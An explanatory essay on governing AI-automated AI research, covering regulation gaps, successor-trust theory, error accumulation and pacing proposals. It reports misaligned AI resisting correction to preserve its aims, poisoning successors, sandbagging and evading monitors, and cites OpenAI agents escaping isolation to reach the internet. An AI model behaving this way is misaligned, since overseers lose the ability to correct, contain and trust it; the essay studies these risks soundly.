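California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of its assessments. But the developer chooses its own methods, and the law doesn't require it to report how much research AI does or how fast progress is. The developer doesn't have to publish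 its report on a new model until it offers the model to others, which may be long after its own researchers start using it.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The reports would help if agents broke out of a test or stole a model. But an intelligence explosion could begin without any incident if the agents became better at their jobs every month.

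The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to consider whether the model can automate AI research. Their main report to regulators is due by the time they put the model on the European market. A company could use a system in its research for months before that, and its duties are less clear for a system it never sells.

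*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, 2026) describes three weaknesses that American and European rules share: it is often unclear whether they cover internal systems, companies assess a system at one moment although it keeps changing, and regulators know much less than the companies do. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't name the indicators that companies should report.

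One proposal is for companies to give standard reports to governments and outside auditors, with the strictest rules for the companies whose systems are best at AI research. The reports would cover spending, the pace of progress, how a company decides to give a new system a larger role in its research, and what has gone wrong with systems already in use. Independent evaluators could test a system before the company's own researchers used it. They could also work permanently inside the company, as American government inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

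Such reports would contain valuable secrets. Competitors could learn a lot about a company's strategy from how it divides its compute, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence might help other developers go faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. But totals could hide the most important development, which is one company progressing much faster than the rest. If four companies progressed at the usual pace and a fifth at three times that pace, the average would be only 1.4 times the usual pace. An outsider would need to see the fifth company's own figures to notice how fast it was progressing.

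## Can each AI system be trusted to build the next?

Figures on spending and speed can't show whether a new AI system still has the aims and limits its developers intended. While people design each system, they can correct a fault in one when they build the next. Once AI does most of the design work, a system with the wrong aims could build its own replacement and pass the fault on to later systems. Researchers studied this problem mathematically long before any AI system could do useful research, and found it hard to describe even an idealised machine that could justify trusting its successor.

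### Approving a design without knowing what it will do

The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, couldn't predict the moves it would play against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If they had been able to, they could have beaten him themselves. But Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that they had good reason to believe it would try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible moves.

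A system that designs a more capable successor can't work out everything the successor will do, because it would then already be as capable as the successor. It has to judge the design in general terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The usual theory of rational choice is little help, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such a reasoner could read a successor's code and know every action the successor would take.

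Deep Blue's programmers also had advantages that AI developers have since lost. Winning at chess has an exact definition, and people had written the search procedure by hand.

### A machine that waits for a proof

One strict approach is to accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It has an ordinary program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, which are the statements a proof may start from. The axioms describe the machine's hardware and software, what its makers know about its surroundings, and the score it has to maximise.

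The machine searches for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now will lead to a higher expected score than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, it makes the switch. Carrying on unchanged includes looking for better rewrites, so the machine won't make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would lead to a higher expected score.

The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher and its axioms. It may also replace the score it is maximising, but only if the new score is provably better by the standard of the old one. If the original score left out something its makers cared about, every later version could leave it out too.

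Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. This didn't trouble Schmidhuber, because he thought people can't do much without a proof either. But AI researchers improve systems without proofs all the time, by trying a change and keeping it if it works.

Schmidhuber's guarantee also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they can't be used to prove a contradiction, and the machine can't prove this itself.

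### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) examines what happens when a machine of this kind considers a successor that reasons by the same rules. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a set of rules can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", the rules can already prove the claim itself.

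Anyone who trusts arithmetic will agree that whatever it proves is true. Oddly, the rules of arithmetic can prove this about a particular claim only if they can already prove the claim itself. To see why, call the rules T and the claim S, and suppose T proves that if S has a proof in T, then S is true.

1. Add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged rules now prove that S has no proof in T.
2. If S has no proof in T, then adding "S is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged rules prove their own consistency.
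3. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can do that. The enlarged rules must therefore be inconsistent.
4. So "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this blocks self-improvement. Their system has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. It takes a different action only if it has a proof from T that the action is safe, meaning that the result will be at least as good as the default's. Suppose the system considers building a successor that works the same way.

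1. It may build the successor only if it can prove from T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, but it can read the successor's code. The code shows that the successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof from T that the departure is safe.
3. The system can therefore prove that every action the successor takes will either be the default or have a proof of safety.
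4. To finish the argument, it has to prove from T that any action with a proof of safety really is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The system would need a proof that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

If T proves only true things, no such proof exists, and the system has to reject the successor, even an exact copy of itself. The successor may be safe, but the system can't show this by the obvious method.

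Fallenstein and Soares found that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a related one. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its own rules are inconsistent. If they are, it could accept any action, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that any rewrite would be better.

### Too much trust

Adding an axiom that successors with the same rules are always right would not fix this, because by Löb's theorem the system could then prove that disastrous actions are safe. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example of how such trust goes wrong. A system has to make sure that a button gets pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later version will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need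 to press it now. Every later version reasons in the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

This is called the procrastination paradox. It depends only on a system having enough trust in its later versions, not on formal logic, so it could also affect systems that don't use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares mention that an attempt to get around Löb's theorem by using probabilities instead of proofs led to almost the same paradox.

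### Partial solutions

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker rules. The rules T₇ include the assumption that T₆ is right, T₆ includes the assumption that T₅ is right, and so on down to T₀. A system that starts with T₇ can approve seven rewrites in a row before no weaker rules are left.

Fallenstein found a better, endless sequence in which each set of rules can be used to show that the next can be trusted. This works only for claims that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. "The AI never destroys the world" is one such claim, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world.

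*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical claim and revises it as it has more time to think. These probabilities work like market prices. If the reasoner gives a claim 50%, traders can buy or sell a share for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking a limited sum.

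Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. If it knew that it would later give a claim a probability above 70%, it would already give the claim about 70% or more. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that the inductor can take account of its future beliefs only with limited precision, so the 70% threshold has to be slightly inexact.

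However, this kind of trust covers only beliefs, and a successor could be right about every fact and still have the wrong goals. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to take effect.

Löb's theorem may be less of an obstacle than it first seemed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to systems that reason with probabilities, and sketches some first results in which such systems keep their properties over time. One researcher who commented on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the logical approach because the probabilistic results looked strong enough. Critics of the whole line of work add that programmers routinely prove useful facts about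 particular programs, even though no method can do so for all programs.

### Tests instead of proofs

The larger difficulty is that none of these results applies to today's AI systems. To prove something about a successor, a designer needs an exact statement of what it should do and a description of it from which its behaviour can be deduced. Nobody knows how to express "it still has the aims we intended" as a statement about the billions of numbers in a neural network, so developers test new systems instead.

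In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement of proof, which they consider impossible to meet in practice. They began with a simple coding agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed its own test records, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then took a coding test and went into the archive if it could still edit code.

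After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, up from 20% at the start. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had started making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Two changes lowered an agent's score but led to a better agent later. A machine that required a proof before each change would probably have rejected both.

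The experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, because the agents changed only their own tools and ways of working. The language model and the procedure for testing and selecting agents stayed the same. If the agents had trained a new model, its aims might have differed from those of the original.

Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests miss some of what people want, such as safety, misalignment could grow from one generation to the next. Even the ability they were trying to improve was hard to test for. They assumed that an agent with a better coding score would also be better at improving itself, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this isn't always true.

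Testing also takes longer as systems get more complex. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) argues that self-improving AI will accumulate hidden faults unless testing grows exponentially, because the number of possible internal states also grows exponentially. Small differences are hard to confirm even in chess. Suppose a new program wins 5,050 games out of 10,000 against the old one, with no draws. If the programs were equally good, the new one would still do at least that well about one time in six. Confirming an improvement of this size would take roughly 40,000 games.

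Rare faults are just as hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a fault. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use.

### Would a system protect its own aims?

An AI system might have its own reasons to keep its successors faithful to its aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any aim would try to preserve it, because a future version with different aims would do less to achieve it. A system that aimed to cure diseases would expect fewer cures from a successor that aimed only to win at chess. Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* but allows for exceptions. For example, a system might change its aims if others could see them and would cooperate only with a system they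 trusted.

If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a great deal depends on the aims of the first system that takes over the research. A system with the intended aims would help people preserve them in the next one, but a misaligned system would try just as hard to pass on the wrong aims and would have a reason to resist attempts to correct them.

The argument assumes that the system has settled aims about the future, which may not be true of a language model whose behaviour varies with its instructions. Even a system with such aims could try to preserve them and fail, since it may be no better than its developers at working out what they are.

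The law professor Peter Salib drew a more hopeful conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argued that a more capable successor with different aims would threaten both people and the system that built it, so an AI system that couldn't align its successor would have good reason not to build one. Good had raised a similar possibility in 1962.

But the system would lose this reason for reluctance as soon as it learned how to pass on its own aims. If those aims were wrong, people would then be in more danger than before. The system may also have no say, because a company decides when to train its next model and could replace a model that refused to help. A system that expected a rival to build a successor first might decide to take the risk, as companies do now. Salib's argument gives some reason to expect an AI system that understands the danger to be reluctant, but people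 couldn't safely rely on that reluctance.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each system has a 99% chance of passing on the intended aims to the next, and a failure is permanent because every later system descends from the faulty one. The chance that the aims survive 50 steps is then 0.99^50, or about 60%. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the chance for even one step.

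| Chance of success at each step | After 9 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 91.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

(Nine steps would be enough for the roughly 500-fold gain in the earlier example of an accelerating laboratory, if each new system was twice as efficient as the last.)

If people find and repair nine out of ten failures along the way, the chance of a lasting failure at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the aims have about a 95% chance of surviving all 50 steps. People who expected a very large number of rewrites were drawn to mathematical proof because a correct proof from true axioms has no error rate that would accumulate with each rewrite.

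The calculation also treats each step as an independent risk. If the 1% represents doubt about whether a company's method works at all, a method that works once will work every time, and the overall chance of success stays at 99% after any number of steps. But the chance of success at each step could fall if more capable systems were harder to test. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have already become harder to oversee.

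Some failures might be deliberate. OpenAI already uses AI agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models, so a misaligned system would have opportunities to influence its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" its successors' development. The figure of nine failures out of ten would then be too optimistic, because a company that used AI to look for failures might be relying on the system that caused them.

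### Evidence from current systems

Nobody has yet seen a misaligned AI system build a line of successors, so the evidence covers only parts of the problem.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting aims it believed its developers wanted, according to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad aims.

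This resembles what Omohundro predicted. But it happened only occasionally, and a model that reasons about its successors hasn't necessarily changed them. The model's good intentions are also only partly reassuring, because if it was wrong about what its developers wanted, it would have been preserving that error.

In the same month, METR published a review by Jurkovic and colleagues of a report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued in the report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

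The review is not evidence that Anthropic's models are misaligned. But a model's limited ability is a poor reason for confidence about its successors, because they are built to remove those limits. Developers would have to check again whether each new system was too weak to do much harm, and at some point one would not be. Good evidence that a model had the intended aims would still be useful when that model helped design the next one.

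The closest thing to a proof about a neural network might be a complete account of how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, moved away from that goal in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

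A complete account may still be possible even though one team has changed its priorities, and more capable AI might help to produce it. But a company that handed its research over to AI now would have to do so without that understanding.

### Can AI do the safety research?

AI can already do some of the work of building the next system. In April 2026, Anthropic published work on an automated researcher for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how people could train AI that is more capable than they are. In the experiments, a weak model takes the place of the people by labeling training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the weak model scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 90% after learning from correct answers, a training method that gets the strong model to 75% using the weak model's labels has closed half the gap.

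Chan and colleagues cite this work as a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, produced better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did. The problem suits AI because every attempt gets a score. The experimenters can calculate that score because they already have the correct answers, but nobody would have those answers for a system that really was more capable than its supervisors. The result is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research on problems with a clear measure of success, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for other safety problems.

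Capability research has more problems where progress can be measured than safety research does. An agent can measure whether a change made training faster, but it has no similar way to measure whether a model's aims are still the intended ones. This difference could affect how much AI speeds up each field. If AI makes half of safety research ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, safety research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. Capability research has slow parts too, so safety research falls behind only if its slow parts make up a larger share of the work.

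Companies could make up some of the difference by putting more resources into safety. A company that spent 5% of its AI labour on safety could double that by giving up about a twentieth of the labour it spends on capability. Zhang and colleagues also suggest directing self-improvement at safety by including it in the tests that decide which agents to keep. This would help only as far as the tests measured safety correctly, since the process would also favour agents that scored well without being safe.

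Safety testing may also be too slow to keep up with development. Some safety research can begin early, on weaker models, and its methods may carry over to stronger ones. But testers can't examine a particular system until it exists, and by then its developers may already be using it to build the next. If a thorough examination takes three months and the company releases a new system every month without waiting for the results, each system will be three generations out of date when its examination ends.

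People would also have to decide how much of the AI's safety research to believe. They don't need to trust a researcher whose results they can check. Fallenstein and Soares used this principle in their idealised system, where an untrusted component suggests actions and a simple one checks the proofs. Some safety research can also be checked. If an AI system finds a fault in a new model, people can confirm it by reproducing the fault. But they have no comparable way to check a report that the new model has no hidden aims, and a misaligned AI system might write the same report.

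## What would slow or stop the process?

If safety tests can't keep up with development, one remedy is to slow development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make this possible. The letter called this "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon but complains that nobody knows what it would involve.

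A company needs chips, time and permission to build its next AI system. A rule could restrict any of these, or it could limit the resulting system and let the company decide how to build it.

### Less compute for research

A cap on research compute reduces how many experiments a company can run and how many AI systems can work on them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each leading company to spend at most 15% of its compute on capability research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

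Progress would be slower, but the chips wouldn't have to sit idle. In one example with a slightly looser cap, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Enforcing the cap requires knowing how companies use their chips. In the full proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log every job with its owner, code and chip time. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company reporting 15% to meet a 15% cap could be using 21%.

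The sorting is difficult because much research improves both capability and safety. Dean and Larsen would count a project as capability research if it improved capability at all, and they admit that there are many edge cases. A company could also rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this problem affects nearly every limit on what goes into AI research, including limits that don't mention compute, because a company can always do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

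### More time between systems

A government could instead make companies wait before they use a new system in their own research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period after a new model finishes training, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). If a thorough examination takes three months, a three-month wait would let testers finish before the system helped build its successor.

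Requiring human approval would also slow the process, but only if people had time to think about what they approved. Suppose a company has a thousand artificial researchers for every human one, and each artificial researcher needs one decision a day. A person who spends an hour on each decision can review eight a day, less than 1% of the total. Approval is more practical for rare, large decisions, such as starting the main training run or giving a new system a role in research.

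Regulators would also have to define what counts as a new system, because a company that improved one model slightly every day might otherwise never have to wait. During the wait, the company would be constantly tempted to break the rule, since it would own a better research system than it was allowed to use.

### Halving compute or adding a wait

The growth model shows how differently these two measures work. Take the accelerating laboratory from Chan and colleagues' example, where λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a version of the equation that includes the compute C that runs the artificial researchers:

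dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is a constant. Halving C once multiplies the speed by 0.5^1.40, or 0.38, so every stage takes 2.6 times as long. The exponent of A doesn't change, so the curve stretches over time but keeps its shape. The model reaches infinity in month 50 instead of month 19.

Now leave compute alone, but let the laboratory replace its artificial researchers only once every six months. Between replacements, research effort stays at the level set by the system in use, Aₙ, so the equation becomes:

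dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × Aₙ^λ

Solving this over a wait of T months gives the next system:

(Aₙ₊₁/Aₙ)^β = 1 + β × c × T × Aₙ^(λ−β)

The constant c is about 0.135 a month, which makes the first doubling take 4.5 months when there is no wait. The right-hand side grows with Aₙ, so each system improves on its predecessor by more than the previous one did. However, growth never becomes infinite, because only two of these improvements fit into a year.

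The table gives efficiency as a multiple of its starting value. The last column adds a second rule, that no system may be more than twice as efficient as the one before.

| After | No limits | Half the compute | Six-month wait | Six-month wait, at most one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | infinite | 5.3 | 24 | 14 |
| 36 months | infinite | 26 | 520 | 58 |
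| 48 months | infinite | 3,300 | 120,000 | 230 |
| 60 months | infinite | infinite | 4 billion | 930 |

For the first four years, halving compute slows the laboratory more than the required wait between generations does. After that, growth with halved compute shoots upwards, while growth with the wait stays finite but is hardly safe. Growth stays steady only when the wait is combined with a limit on the size of each step. The earlier examples with a minimum generation time showed less explosive growth because they assumed one doubling per generation, which a rule that sets only the interval wouldn't guarantee.

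The compute column is probably too optimistic, because a λ of 1.40 is unrealistically high. With λ at 0.7 and the same growth exponent, every stage would take only 1.6 times as long. The model also leaves out experiments. If they are hard to replace, a cut in compute would be more effective than it is in the model. Unless the cap stayed in place, a company whose computing capacity grew at the worldwide AI rate of 3.3-fold a year would make up for a single cut in about seven months.

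### Why compute thresholds miss strong models

A limit on capability needs a way to identify the systems it covers. Lawmakers have often used training compute for this. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes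 reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

A rule that covered only models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. It might still have covered the strongest, because, as someone replying to backslashN pointed out, Kaplan's statement was about "most" models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more. SB 53 also places its duties on companies, so a developer that has trained even one model above that threshold remains subject to the law.

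The gap is likely to widen. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. If it rises tenfold every year, the highest published estimate, the same capability will take 10^24 operations after two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold without knowing how fast, and each reduction would cover more companies with less advanced models.

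A compute threshold for single models also doesn't cover most research. A thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each use 10^26 in total, but each one falls far below the threshold. An automated laboratory could make a long series of discoveries this way before it trained a model large enough to reach the threshold. A cap on a company's total research compute would cover those experiments.

One great advantage of compute is that a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are good evidence against using compute to judge a single model's capability, but they don't show that a cap on total research compute would fail.

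### Measuring capability instead

Ord includes a speed limit on capability among the options, as do Chan and colleagues. The limit would apply however a company made its progress. It would need a measure that works across companies, is available early and is hard to manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in November 2026.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends setting a common limit for AI developers based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Better models have lower scores, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. For scale, a model that gave each correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Developers would agree not to go below the limit until they could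 understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for lifting it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Such a limit might have to take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the old rate but takes less than seven weeks at the new one.

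Kaplan thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after its initial training. But he gives three reasons it would make a poor limit by itself.

Log-perplexity, also called loss, doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

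A company could also make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, by changing how it trains. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that switched to another training objective and claimed to have good reasons.

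Finally, a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says Anthropic also worries that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

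Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If the first treats the word as one piece, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits the word into two pieces with a probability of 1 in 4 each, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

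Anthropic therefore had an interest in arguing against the simplest version of its rival's proposal. But Kaplan's comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 uses only OpenAI's models, so it would hold even if the two companies cut text the same way.

Kaplan would keep perplexity and add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Overall capability can't be known until the model exists, and the best models already score close to the maximum on many tests. A model good at evading monitoring might also evade the test. METR, even with staff inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the speed-up there.

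A limit also changes companies' incentives. Companies now want high scores because they attract customers. If high scores could stop their research, companies would have a reason to test carelessly or to train a model to do badly on the tests. Outside testers would need enough access to look for abilities that a company had hidden. A limit that took effect as soon as any one measure crossed its threshold would also help, because a company would have to manipulate every measure to avoid it.

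Even with a perfect measure, a monthly limit would not fit well with how companies work, because capability increases in jumps. If a rule allowed 15 points a year on Anthropic's index, the step from GPT-4o to o1 would have exceeded a year's allowance. OpenAI could have delayed the release, but the more capable system would already have existed inside the company. A useful limit would have to cover internal use, and developers would have to forecast a model's score before training it.

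### Permission to continue

Other rules would decide whether a company may continue automated research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow it only if companies met conditions such as monitoring the research reliably and consulting more of the people it affects. They also suggest isolated facilities and ways to pause particular jobs in data centres. Ord's list includes pauses at set levels of capability and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

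| Measure | What someone would have to know | How it could fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions | What counts as adequate monitoring | The company judges itself | Delay until it meets the conditions |
| Pause at a set level | When a system has reached that level | The company has used the system before anyone tests it | Delayed products and benefits |
| Isolated facility | Every route by which a system could get out | The system finds a route nobody considered | Slower work without the internet |
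| Halting particular jobs | Which jobs are AI research | Research jobs look like customers' jobs | A mistake could cut off customers or safety monitors |
| Ban on automated AI research | Where help with coding ends and automated research begins | Companies relabel the research | Loss of AI's help with safety research |

Anthropic has already tried a conditional delay. In late 2026, it decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a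 three-month lead.

The delay shows that a company can stop for a while without waiting for a disaster. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep to a condition that takes years to meet, and Anthropic set the standard itself. Amodei also wants legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among his principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access. Such evaluators could check whether a company had met its conditions.

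Isolation would do little to slow the loop, because a company with enough chips could run all of it inside the isolated facility. Isolation is meant to stop a system from copying itself elsewhere or acting on the outside world, and companies can get this wrong. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they set up a message board and got onto the internet.

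A ban would be the most direct measure and the hardest to define. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop most of the company's current work. A narrower ban could forbid AI systems from starting to train their successors without a human decision. That would be easier to enforce, but a company could comply just by having an employee start each training run.

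### Moving effort to safety

Governments could also change what research the AI systems do. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes, grants of compute, and promises to buy a useful product once somebody develops it. These are easier to introduce than a ban because companies can gain from them. But they work only if somebody can recognise useful safety research, and companies have a strong incentive to describe work they wanted to do anyway as safety research.

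The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving chips from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Moving them from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. However, the company also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models.

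In Gan's main case, moving compute from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is still too high to count as a solution. When the chance started at 25%, it fell to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. This small difference counts against the idea that compute for safety must come from capability research, but the result depends on how much extra compute adds to safety knowledge. It may add much less than Gan assumes if the hardest safety problems have no clear measure of success.

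### Objections to limits

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Even a rule that applies equally to every company can help the leader. If each may use at most 15% of its chips for capability research, a company with a million chips may use 150,000, while a rival with 100,000 may use 15,000. The leader keeps its advantage, and the rival can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. Limiting every company to the same number of research chips would remove that advantage, but it would encourage companies to split up. Published rules and independent auditors would make favouritism easier to see, though they wouldn't prevent a government from choosing rules that suited its favourite.

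Companies could also hide research, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this is easier than people thought. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 32,000 chips three months, and an installation that large is hard to keep secret. But if efficiency triples in a year, the same result would then take about 11,000 chips, and a secret project wouldn't need to match the leaders to be dangerous. Rising efficiency is a reason to expect any limit to weaken over time, so people would have to use the delay well.

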